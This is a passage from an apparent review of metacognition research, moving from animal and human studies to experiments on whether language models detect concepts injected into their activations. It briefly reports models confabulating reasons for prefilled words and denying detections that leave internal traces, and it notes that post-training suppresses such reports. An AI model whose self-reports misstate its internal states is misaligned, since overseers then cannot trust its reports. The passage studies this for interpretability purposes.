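Carruthers predicted from this that people who have difficulty representing mental states would still skip the right trials but would be worse at judging their own uncertainty. In 2019 Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and others reported testing this with autistic adults and matched non-autistic adults. Both groups did a skipping task modelled on the monkey experiments, and a second task with similar materials in which they reported how confident they were. The autistic adults skipped as well as the others, but their confidence judgements were worse. People's skill at understanding other minds was related to their confidence judgements but not to their skipping. In both groups, the correlation between the two tasks was close to zero.

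The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because noise in either measure would push a real correlation towards zero. The selective difficulty in the autistic group is more informative. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that people might still have two separate metacognitive abilities, only one of which depends on understanding minds, but they see little reason to believe this.

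### Feelings of ease and difficulty

The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks there are good reasons to believe that controlling one's thinking doesn't require a concept of a mental state. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, Proust (2019) defines metacognition as monitoring and control. She objects to including second-order representation in the definition because experiments should settle whether metacognition requires it. On her view, people have both a conceptual form of metacognition, which relies on beliefs about themselves and their abilities, and a procedural form, which requires no concept of a mental state. She holds that animals and very young children have only the procedural form.

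Procedural metacognition works through feelings. When you try to remember a name, the attempt has properties such as how soon an answer starts to form, how long the answer takes and how many rival answers come up. Over many attempts, the brain learns which of these properties tend to go with success. The properties then produce a feeling that the name is coming, or that something about the answer is off, and the feeling guides the decision to go on or give up. It can guide you without your knowing what caused it, and it can guide a child who doesn't yet know what remembering is.

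Some of Proust's evidence comes from children whose behaviour tracks their accuracy better than their reports do. In an experiment she ran with two colleagues, three-and-a-half-year-olds learned which object went with which animal, then picked the right object from four and rated their confidence on a row of smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly. This is evidence of monitoring without accurate report, though not of control, since looking at a face doesn't control anything. Another experiment provides evidence of control. Children of about the same age could skip memory questions, and when they later had to answer all of them, they did better on the ones they had accepted than on the ones they had skipped.

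Proust also cites a study of rats whose results are harder to explain as learning about rewards. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours and indicated which was stronger. The reward for a correct choice came only after several seconds, and a rat could give up waiting and start a new trial. The rats sometimes chose correctly and sometimes wrongly on the same mixture, and they tended to abandon the trials on which they had chosen wrongly. The activity of about a fifth of the cells in one frontal brain area predicted whether the choice was correct. Proust concludes that the rats could not simply have learned how much each odour was worth.

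However, the same mixture may not smell exactly the same on every sniff. If a rat had learned that ambiguous smells rarely lead to a reward, its estimate would vary between trials with the same mixture and would still be about the smell. The rat study rules out a crude account on which each stimulus has a fixed value, but not the more flexible account that Carruthers and Williams defend.

Proust thinks much of her dispute with Carruthers is about words, since he accepts that animals have feelings such as uncertainty and curiosity and that these feelings guide behaviour. They still disagree about what the feelings track. Carruthers thinks they track opportunities and rewards in the world, and Proust thinks they also track how well the animal's own processing is going. Carruthers worries that her view makes metacognition trivial, because the system that guides our limbs also predicts results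 and checks feedback. Proust replies that the limb system runs automatically, whereas procedural metacognition produces conscious feelings that an agent can act on or set aside.

Proust's reply is hard to apply to a language model, because we don't know whether a model feels anything. But the distinction between a signal that many different decisions can use and a trigger for a single response doesn't depend on feelings. If the same activity made a model recompute a sum, ask for more information and hedge its answer, that activity would have a function close to the one Proust gives to feelings.

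### What reports are for

If feelings or estimates of risk are enough for control, it is less clear why people also need to be able to say "I'm not sure". *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) proposes that reportable metacognition exists so that people can coordinate with one another.

Shea and colleagues begin with control within one individual. Suppose that the average firing rate of a group of neurons represents the length of a line. The spread of firing rates across the group shows how closely the neurons match, and so how reliable the representation is. The spread only carries this information unless the brain also uses it to set how much weight the perception gets. If the brain does, they count the spread as a metacognitive representation, even though it is unconscious and involves no concepts. They therefore agree with Carruthers that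 metacognition requires representing something about one's own processing, and with Proust that many animals have it.

Ordinary learning can tune this kind of control within one brain, because all the information is in the same place, but not across two people, since my brain has no access to the spread of firing rates in yours. Shea and colleagues think that a slower system, using working memory, solves this problem by selecting some of the information and putting it into a form that people can express. One hunter can then tell another that he is confident about where a rabbit is. The slower system also works out what to do with such messages. When it can't get an estimate directly, it infers one from several weak cues, which leaves more room for error.

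The theory fits the finding that two people make better joint judgements about what they see when they tell each other how sure they are. It also predicts that preventing a pair from discussing their confidence should harm their performance in a way that preventing them from discussing the task itself does not. Shea and colleagues said in 2014 that the evidence for their hypothesis was still limited, and the claim about evolution is especially hard to test. The proposed structure can be right even if that claim is wrong. If reports draw on the same low-level information as control but pass through an extra stage of selection and interpretation, a report can be wrong while control works well. Instructions and shared beliefs can in turn change how people control their thinking.

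### Judgement, effort and error in people

Learners tend to restudy what they believe they haven't learned, but their choices might depend on how well they have actually learned the material rather than on what they believe. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that causes learners to misjudge how well they have learned it.

In 2008, Janet Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn tested whether people's judgements of what they have learned affect what they choose to study. People studied word pairs in two rounds. Some pairs appeared three times in the first round and once in the second, while others appeared once and then three times. By the end, people remembered the two sets equally well, but they judged that they had learned the first set better, apparently because their judgements still reflected the first round. When they chose what to study again, they followed these mistaken judgements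 and favoured the second set. In another experiment, people made their judgements after a delay, and both the error and the difference in study choices disappeared.

This is good evidence that something other than actual learning affects both judgements and study choices. The judgement itself might guide the choice, or an earlier impression (a sense that a pair is familiar, say) might lead separately to the judgement and the choice.

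People also don't always act on their judgements of what they know. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* notes that someone might give low ratings to 40 out of 60 items but be reluctant to restudy all 40 because that takes effort. *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices* found that people choose more items for restudy when they have to judge their learning, so asking for the judgement can itself affect the choice. Researchers who measure report and control together need to account for this effect, particularly in a language model, where the report becomes part of the text the model reads next.

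People may judge an item to be hard because they spent a long time studying it, though we usually suppose that the judgment comes first and leads them to spend more time. Koriat (2008), in *Easy Comes, Easy Goes?*, started from the finding that the longer people choose to study an item, the less likely they are to recall it, and he found that their predictions about their own memory make use of this relationship. On this account, control comes first and informs monitoring, because a learner keeps studying until the item seems to have stuck, then notices how long that took and concludes that the item is hard.

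Effort can also raise confidence. Proust describes further work by Koriat's group in which people put more effort into a task because they expected a bigger reward, and became more confident as a result. Ten extra seconds on a word pair can therefore lower or raise a learner's confidence, depending on whether the learner spent them because the pair was difficult or because the expected reward was bigger.

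Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump's 2010 study of skilled typists separates report from control more sharply. The typists copied words while a computer program secretly corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into some words they had typed correctly. When asked, the typists mostly took credit for the corrected words and blame for the inserted mistakes. But their typing slowed after their own mistakes, even those the program had corrected, and did not slow after the inserted ones.

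In Science News' *The fingers don't lie*, Logan suggests that a lower system does the work and a higher one assigns credit and blame. The typists' reports and their slowing after mistakes clearly depended on different evidence, but the typists may still have had some access to their keystrokes. They may have briefly sensed a slip and then trusted the screen, which is usually right. Slowing down is also only a modest form of control, because it does not fix the mistake.

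### Four causal arrangements

Suppose that something pushes a wrong figure into a language model's activity while it is solving a problem, before the figure appears in any text. The model might report that something is off, and it might also keep the figure out of its answer. At least four causal arrangements could produce these two behaviours:

- In a shared store, the wrong figure enters a set of representations that many processes can read. One process uses them to produce reports and another uses them to make corrections, while others use them for ordinary reasoning.
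- In a chain, a monitor registers that something has gone wrong. Corrections happen only when the monitor triggers them, and reports draw on the same monitor.
- With separate monitors, one component registers the disturbance and produces reports, and a different component registers it and produces corrections.
- With no monitor, the right and wrong figures compete in ordinary first-order processing, and the right one sometimes wins because the problem supports it better. Reports come from somewhere else, such as a habit of expressing doubt about hard problems.

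The chain is closest to Nelson and Narens's model. Carruthers's account of the macaque has no metacognitive monitor, and he would explain the human reports as interpretations made afterward. The typists seem to have separate monitors. Metcalfe and Finn's results are consistent with either a shared store or a chain.

To see how the arrangements differ, suppose the model reports 60% of the disturbances and corrects 40% (both numbers are invented). Suppose also that a researcher can remove one component without damaging the others, that nothing else compensates for the loss, and that the model never reports or corrects anything when there is no disturbance.

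| Arrangement | Component removed | Reports | Corrections | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 60% | 40% | Intact |
| Shared store | The store | 0% | 0% | Impaired |
| Chain | The monitor | 0% | 0% | Intact |
| Separate monitors | The monitor for reports | 0% | 40% | Intact |
| Separate monitors | The monitor for corrections | 60% | 0% | Intact |
| No monitor | A part that carries unused information about the disturbance | 60% | 40% | Intact |

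Reports and corrections both fall to zero whether the model has a shared store or a chain, so they can't distinguish the two. The researcher also has to check whether the model can still reason with the figures in the problem. Losing the store should damage that ability, but losing a dedicated monitor should not.

The last row covers information that a probe could read but the model doesn't use, so removing it changes nothing. If there is no monitor, removing information should reduce corrections only when the removal damages the processing that solves problems.

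Koriat's finding adds a causal path from control back to report. Suppose a model has separate monitors for corrections and reports, and 20 percentage points of its 60% report rate arise because it detects its own extra work. Removing the correction monitor would then reduce corrections to zero and reports to 40%. A researcher who ignored this path might mistakenly think that both abilities relied on the removed monitor.

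### Correlations and dissociations

A model may correct more of the disturbances that it reports even if neither ability depends on the other, because a strong disturbance is easier to report and may also be easier to correct. Checking whether reporting and correcting go together is therefore no substitute for the removals.

The invented figures can illustrate this too. Suppose that half of the disturbances are weak and half are strong. The model reports 30% of the weak ones and 90% of the strong ones, and it corrects 10% of the weak ones and 70% of the strong ones. Overall, it still reports 60% and corrects 40%. Suppose also that reporting a disturbance of a given strength doesn't change how likely the model is to correct it. The model then both reports and corrects 3% of the weak disturbances (0.3 × 0.1) and 63% of the strong ones (0.9 × 0.7), or 33% overall. It therefore corrects 55% of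 the disturbances it reports (33/60) but only 17.5% of those it doesn't (7/40).

The example is constructed so that noticing a disturbance doesn't help the model correct it, but anyone who saw only the last two figures would conclude that it does. The difference disappears if we compare disturbances of equal strength, but strength is only one possible common cause of noticing and correction. For example, some problems may be easier than others, and some wrong figures may be more conspicuous.

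Removing a component gives better evidence, because the researcher chooses what changes. If the removal abolishes reports but leaves corrections intact, the result is a one-way dissociation. Both abilities could still depend on the same signal, with reports requiring more of it. For example, if the signal normally has a strength of 10, a report requires at least 8 and a correction requires at least 4, then a removal that halves the signal to 5 would stop reports but not corrections.

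A double dissociation also includes the reverse case, in which removing a different part of the model stops corrections but leaves reports intact. The single signal can't produce this result, because whenever it is strong enough for a report, it is also strong enough for a correction. Some part of the model must therefore contribute to corrections but not to reports.

That part might come late, however. A single early component could detect the disturbance and send the result down two branches, one leading to reports and one to corrections. Cutting the first branch would then give 0% reports and 40% corrections, and cutting the second would give 60% reports and 0% corrections, the same results the table shows for separate monitors. To tell the two arrangements apart, the researcher has to look further upstream for a component whose removal abolishes both abilities but leaves ordinary reasoning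 intact. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

The typists slowed down after mistakes that they didn't report and reported mistakes that didn't slow them down. But a typist can't check either the screen or her keystrokes without knowing which word she meant to type, so both checks probably depend on the same representation of that word. Separate routes can also join at a later stage. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, found that different injected concepts affect different early features of a model, which then act on a common set of later features. A system can therefore have separate routes at some stages and shared ones at others.

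### Correct reports that bypass the state

Everything so far assumes that a correct report about a state comes from that state. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) explains why it may not. When researchers alter a state and the model's report changes to match, they hope that the altered state caused the new report. But the intervention could have changed the report by a path that doesn't pass through the state. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing.

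Suppose researchers train a model on examples of risky choices, then ask about its attitude to risk, and it accurately reports that it likes taking risks. That report may be based on the disposition that now drives its choices. Or the training may have had two separate effects, making the model choose riskier options and making it more likely to describe itself as a risk-taker. In both cases the report is accurate and changed with the training, but it depends on the disposition only in the first.

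In an unfamiliar situation, a stored belief such as "I take risks" may no longer be true, but a report that depends on the current state can change with that state.

In principle, researchers can test this directly by repeating an intervention while holding the state in question at its normal value, for example with activation patching. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the intervention first raised reports from 0% to 60%. If reports fall back to 0% when the state is held at its normal value, they depended on the state, whereas if they stay at 60%, they bypassed it. A fall to 45% would suggest that most of the effect bypassed the state. In practice, researchers rarely know exactly which activity makes up the state, and they can't easily change it without also changing other things.

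Morris and Plunkett therefore look for interventions that could not plausibly produce the correct report directly. They originally thought that concept injection met this condition, at least for detection. Injecting a vector for text in capital letters might make a model mention capitals, so correct identification proves little. But the vector is unrelated to the idea of an injection, so it was hard to see how it could directly make the model report one.

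A reader's comment under their post suggested how a model might claim to have noticed an injected concept without having noticed it. In the comment's analogy, a playwright will win $1,000 if he can work the word "aardvark" naturally into a play about a brain surgeon. He writes a scene in which the surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether she feels anything. The playwright has her answer "yes" so that she can then say she sees an aardvark. He isn't reporting anyone's experience. An injected concept might similarly incline a model to steer the conversation towards that concept, and claiming to have noticed an injection would be a natural way to do it.

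Morris and Plunkett added a note conceding that concept injection might not avoid the problem after all. Lindsey then tried a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it had noticed nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without falsely answering "yes". The results were similar, which makes it less likely that the model had been answering "yes" just to bring up the concept, but doesn't rule out subtler explanations.

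Bypassing can distort comparisons between report and control as well. A single intervention might make a model more likely to express doubt and, by a different path, more likely to recompute its answer. Both behaviours would then increase together even if neither depended on the state the researcher meant to change. Reports can also change while the intervention stays the same. Konrad found in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* that misleading examples in the prompt pulled models' reports towards the answers in those examples.

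## Whether models register changes made to their internal states

Concept injection changes a model's internal activity without changing the text it reads. Researchers know which concept they injected and when, so they can check whether the model's report is correct. Most later studies have reused Lindsey's version of the experiment, often with nearly the same prompt.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

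Lindsey first built a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and recorded its activity just before it began to answer. He then subtracted the average activity for other words, which removes what the prompts have in common and leaves something close to the concept itself.

Lindsey then told the model in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activity and would do so on half of the trials. In the last line, which began the first trial, he asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On an injection trial, he added the vector to the model's activity at one layer, from the line break before that last line until the model finished answering. On a control trial he added nothing, so any claim to detect a thought was a false alarm.

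Another model graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim a detection before first mentioning the concept, and name the right concept. The order matters because a steered model can notice the concept in its own output and infer that it was injected. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt "like my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought, which it could have inferred by rereading its own sentence.

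Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of injection trials. The nine production Claude models gave essentially no false alarms, and Opus 4.1 gave none in 100 control trials. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 20%. However, the 20% comes from the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4.1 did worse at most other layers.

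The failures varied with the strength of the injection. If it was weak, the model usually reported nothing. If it was too strong, the concept dominated the output. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. In one case, a model injected with "ocean" said it detected no injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

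To check whether injection simply made a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model would normally answer with no. The rate of yes answers didn't rise. The results did depend on the explanation in the prompt, though. When he left it out and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers hinted at the injected concept in a way that suggested introspection.

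Opus 4.1 was the newest model in these experiments. The two most capable models performed best, but among the other seven, performance didn't track capability closely, so later models won't necessarily do better.

### Disowning a word

Lindsey tested whether injecting a concept makes the model hallucinate text, so that it reports "bread" as if it had read the word. He injected a concept while the model was reading an unrelated sentence. In one version he asked what word it was thinking about, and in another he asked it to copy out the sentence. Every model tested did both well above chance, and the Opus models did best. An injected concept can evidently influence the answer without overwriting the text.

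Lindsey then used a similar set-up to test whether models consult their earlier states when not directly asked to introspect. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled the answer, meaning he wrote in a random word for the model. In the next turn he asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

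When he went back and injected the concept "bread" at the positions of the sentence, before the prefilled answer "bread", Opus 4.1 tended to accept the word as its own and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept for a random other word, or injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer, didn't have this effect. So the model's judgement depended on whether the content of its activity before the word appeared matched the word.

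Lindsey describes two ways a model could make this judgement. It could look up a stored "intention", a representation of what it had been about to say, or it could work out afresh what it would have said given the sentence. The experiment shows that the judgement depends on more than the raw text, but explanations between these two are also possible. If the injection made the sentence seem to be about food, a model that reconsidered the sentence would also find "bread" a natural answer. Calling the altered activity an intention is therefore an interpretation, though a reasonable one.

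The prefill effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the concept slightly more than halfway through the model. Injecting it at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect. He concludes that models probably have several introspective mechanisms for different purposes.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated the two and found that models are much better at detection. They tested two large open models, Qwen3-235B (from the Chinese company Alibaba) and Llama 3.1 405B, on 821 concepts. Averaged over injection strengths, the results at the best layers were:

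| Model | Highest detection rate | Highest rate of correct identification | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These rates leave out garbled and off-topic answers, which were common at high injection strengths. Qwen's two figures also come from different layers. It detected injections best at layer 30 and identified them best at layer 70.

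When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Lindsey noted that "apple" and "elephant" were the most common false alarms from a variant of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. Qwen's high rate of "apple" answers has little to do with injection, since the model gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. But Llama gives it only 0.01%, so a general tendency to say "apple" can't fully explain these errors.

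Wrong answers other than "apple" also tended to be concrete, pleasant words, whatever the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the detection mechanism is "content-agnostic", meaning that it registers that something is unusual but not what. They argue that if it had partial access to the content, wrong guesses should be related to the right answer, as when someone who can't quite recall "violin" says "cello".

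Steering is a likely explanation for the cases where models name the injected concept correctly, since an injected "bread" vector makes the model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has detected anything. Two of their results support this. Correct identification dropped sharply when the injection stopped before the model began its answer, and correct names came later in the answer than wrong ones, possibly because steering takes time to override the default guess.

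Lederman and Mahowald also tried to shift identification without shifting detection. In the standard prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". As a hint, they replaced this with the name of the concept, so the model appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. On control trials, the hint did not lead either model to report an injection. On injection trials, it raised Qwen's correct identifications by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detections by up to 11.4. For Llama, the largest gains were 9.3 and 7.8 points.

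The hint would be expected to help a model name the concept, because it is in the text. The lack of false alarms is more informative. Neither model reported an injection when only an out-of-place word appeared, so they are unlikely to detect injections by looking for oddities in the conversation. The experiment is weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms, because the hint raised both rates, and by similar amounts in Llama.

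The evidence that models detect injections is weaker than the absence of false alarms suggests. Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts and asked several questions whose answer should have been no. At many layers, Qwen answered yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. With a strong injection at layer 30, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often at that layer when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so some of its detections are probably genuine. But the 53.9% must include some yes answers that the injection would have produced for almost any question of this form.

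The prompt can also mask the effect completely. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B under 24 prompting conditions. In one, the model distinguished injection trials from control trials with 75.2% accuracy. Adding a document in favour of introspection cut this to 37.9%, mainly because the model then reported injections on 97% of control trials. The model's activity carried at most 0.92 bits of information about which concept had been injected, less than the one bit needed to distinguish between two equally likely concepts.

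### Injections and strange prompts

Singh and colleagues accept that some models detect injections, but ask what those models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activity" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model that could detect only that its state was unusual would therefore get every answer right, even if it couldn't tell an altered internal state from a strange input.

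To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition. They put a series of sentences before the usual instructions, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept, could think of nothing else and had to bring the concept into every response, but they did not change its internal activity. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often called these trials injections. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered "injection" on 48.5% of gaslight trials but on only 10.9% of trials with a real injection.

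This version of the test is a little unfair, because a model that has been told to obsess about sushi has no accurate answer to choose. Something really did make it think about sushi. In a second version, the model could therefore also answer that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows with one of the two wordings they tried:

| What the researchers did | Model says: nothing | Model says: injection | Model says: prompt manipulation |
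|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The results support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the model can't reliably tell the two interventions apart. On injection trials, it was almost as likely to report a manipulated prompt as an injection. But when it reported either intervention, it chose "injection" slightly more often after a real injection (52%) than after a manipulated prompt (38%). With the other wording it was near chance, and the remaining models did no better, so I would give this difference little weight. Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

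Two features of the experiment limit how much it can tell us about Lindsey's results. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer at which each model detected injections best, and for most models it was very early. For Llama 3.1 70B it was layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's best layer was two thirds of the way through. An injection so close to the input may be hard to distinguish from a change in the input. Singh and colleagues also point out that knowing where a state came from is different from representing it. A model could correctly represent that it was preoccupied with sushi without knowing why, much as people often can't say why a song is stuck in their head.

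### Finding the altered position

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that anomaly detection and introspection are not mutually exclusive, since detecting an internal change can meet Lindsey's criteria for introspection. They also designed a task that is harder to pass with only a vague sense that something is unusual.

The model reads a list of ten words, each with a label such as a digit. The researchers either inject a concept at the position of one word or do nothing, and the model must give the affected word's label or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model has no earlier output to reread, and no second model has to interpret the answer. A bias towards saying yes wouldn't help the model pick the right word out of ten.

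Three small models named the right position far more often than the 10% expected from guessing among the ten. Averaged over six kinds of label, Qwen3 4B was right on 54.5% of injection trials, Llama 3.1 8B on 44.3% and Gemma 3 12B on 66.0%. But they also produced many more false alarms than the large models in Lindsey's task. With no injection, Qwen named a position on 10.6% of trials, Llama on 37.2% and Gemma on 12.2%. Llama's false-alarm rate was almost 87% when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

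The injections were also unusually favourable to the models. Zou and colleagues screened the vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the models located best, and injected them in the first few layers at three to six times the size of the activity already there. The accuracies therefore apply to large changes of a kind the models are known to respond to, and would be lower for an average concept.

Two control experiments test the anomaly objection. In the first, the researchers put the concept word itself into the list and injected nothing. The models identified its position on only 1% to 11% of trials, so an out-of-place word doesn't have the same effect as an injection. In the second, they injected random directions of the same size as the concept vectors. The models named the right position on 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of trials, and reported a change about as rarely as when there was none.

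The second result counts against the simplest kind of anomaly detector, one that fires whenever the activity becomes too large. It doesn't rule out a detector that responds to only some kinds of unusual activity. The comparison is also uneven, because the concepts had passed a screening and the random directions hadn't. Lindsey had found that Opus 4.1 reported random vectors on 9 of 100 trials when they were large enough.

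### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that produce these reports. They used activation patching at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers, and found two groups of heads.

The first group consists of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads. Copying the outputs of such heads from an injection run into a run without injection made the models report a position much more often. For Gemma, the rate rose from 12.2% to 62.6%. Copying in the other direction, from a clean run into an injection run, made the models answer "none". (The researchers selected the heads separately for the two directions, and about half of them appear in both sets.)

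The second group, the router heads, consists of only one or two heads in a later layer that help select the position. In an injection run, they attend more to the token just after the altered word. When the researchers forced these heads to attend to a different place in the list, the models named that place on 63% of trials for Qwen, 70% for Llama and 36% for Gemma.

To see how the groups work together, the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, and put both into a clean run:

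| Measure | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the router heads' position | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Names the gate heads' position | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Names any one of the other eight, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

These are shares of all trials, including the many on which the model answered "none". Among trials on which the model named a position, its answer followed the router heads about 76% of the time for Qwen, 51% for Llama and 66% for Gemma. The router heads clearly affect the named position more than the gate heads do, partly because of how the gate heads were chosen. In searching for them, the researchers fixed the router heads' attention on the correct place so that the search would favour heads that affect whether the model reports anything. Both groups also affect how often the model reports a change, so their roles are not fully separate.

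The gate heads also help to explain why models locate some concepts better than others. The easily located concepts caused slightly larger changes in these heads' input, by 4% to 22% depending on the model and measure. There was a larger difference in how closely those changes matched what the heads respond to, from 13% to almost fourfold. A large internal change can therefore go unreported because the heads that would pass it on respond only weakly to it.

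### A default answer of "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection in Lindsey's original task to a circuit with a different kind of gate. It mainly studies Gemma 3 27B, with 500 concepts injected at layer 37 of 62. The researchers found the circuit using transcoders, which are trained to stand in for a model's MLPs and break their computation into more interpretable parts called features.

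On this account, the model answers "no" by default, and gate features in the later layers promote that answer. Soon after the point of injection, other features, called evidence carriers, respond more strongly the larger the disturbance is. They suppress the gate features, which lets the model report a detection. MLPs about 70% of the way through the model are both necessary and sufficient for detection, while naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models often detect an injection and then name the wrong concept.

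Zou and colleagues object that transcoders only approximate a model, so the features may not match its computation exactly. Their analysis covers attention heads but not MLPs, and the two studies also use different tasks and models. The two circuits might be parts of one larger mechanism, but nobody has shown this.

A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that means "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests this by comparing the concepts that Gemma detected often with those it detected rarely. One direction separates the two groups fairly well. When the researchers gave the often-detected concepts the other group's values along this direction, the detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. But when they swapped everything except this direction, the rate fell almost as far, to 44.4%.

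Researchers also injected the difference between two concepts, *A* − *B*, and its exact opposite, *B* − *A*. If a single direction determined the answer, at most one of the two could trigger a detection. Among pairs of often-detected concepts, both triggered one 23.3% of the time. A bias towards answering "yes" may contribute to detection, but this result suggests it can't fully explain it.

The same study tested whether models claim to detect an injection only as an excuse to talk about the injected concept. It used prompts that removed this incentive, including one that rewarded the model for detecting an injection and penalised it for mentioning any concept. Models still detected some injections and raised no false alarms, which makes this explanation less likely.

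Models acquire the ability in post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its claims didn't distinguish between the two. For the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, the researchers tested versions saved after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, didn't help. The model could first tell the trials apart after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

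The ability seems to depend on comparing better and worse answers during training. When the researchers repeated this stage of training, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. Shuffling the preferences reduced the gap to 0.6 points, and training the model only to imitate the better answers left false alarms more common than detections. The training data didn't need to cover any particular subject. It isn't clear why learning to prefer some answers to others should teach a model to detect changes to its own activity, though it might at least teach the model not to make claims at random.

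### When the report is missing

Post-training also seems to reduce detection. Assistants learn to refuse certain requests, and many learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activity and injected concepts at half the usual strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rate at which Gemma both detected a concept and identified it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

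The model may have become more sensitive, or it may only have become more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. It assumes that the evidence on each trial follows one bell curve when there is no injection and another, shifted upwards, when there is, and that the model says yes above some threshold. The distance between the curves measures sensitivity:

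*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. After the removal, *d*′ = 0.35 − (−1.45) = 1.8. If sensitivity had been the same beforehand, a detection rate of 10.8% would imply false alarms on only about 0.1% of control trials, which would easily show up as 0%. The figures are therefore compatible with Gemma having had the same evidence all along and merely needing less of it to say yes.

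Lederman and Mahowald found more direct signs of unreported evidence. They examined trials in which Qwen and Llama had denied detecting an injection, using the logit lens, a method that converts activity at earlier layers into word probabilities the way the model's final step does. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but it fell again in the late layers. A general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the rise, because the ratio went down when the researchers injected concepts and asked ordinary questions whose answer was no.

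A higher ratio of "yes" to "no" need not mean that "yes" was ever the more likely answer. If "no" starts out a million times as likely as "yes", it is still a thousand times as likely after the ratio rises a thousandfold. The logit lens also reads the middle layers as if the model were about to answer from them. But the injection clearly left a trace that did not show in the final answer.

Intervening on the gate heads shows the same thing. Zou and colleagues reset the gate heads in an injection run to their clean values and supplied the router heads with outputs from an injection run, so that position information was available. Qwen still answered "none" on 76.3% of trials, Llama on 53.9% and Gemma on 73.7%, compared with 37.7%, 25.3% and 23.8% without the intervention.

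A model's denial that it noticed an injection is therefore poor evidence that the injection left nothing inside it for other processes to use. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 failed to report and name the injected concept on about 80% of trials even at the best setting, and in some of those trials it may have detected the change but failed to turn that detection into an answer. In the calm ocean example, the injected concept shaped the sentence in which the model denied noticing it.

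## Whether models can raise or suppress an internal state on instruction

In concept injection, a researcher changes a model's activity and the model reports on it. In experiments on control, the researcher instead gives the model an instruction and measures whether its activity changes. Neuroscientists do this with people in neurofeedback. For example, a person looks at a frightening picture, such as one of a spider, while a computer converts their brain activity into a fear score and displays it. The person then tries to lower the score using any mental strategy, such as imagining a less threatening spider.

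*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It tested whether the models could report where their activity lay along a chosen direction, and whether they could shift that activity along it.

### Labels made from a model's own activity

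The experiment used 1,200 short first-person descriptions of behaviour, some morally acceptable and some not. It went as follows:

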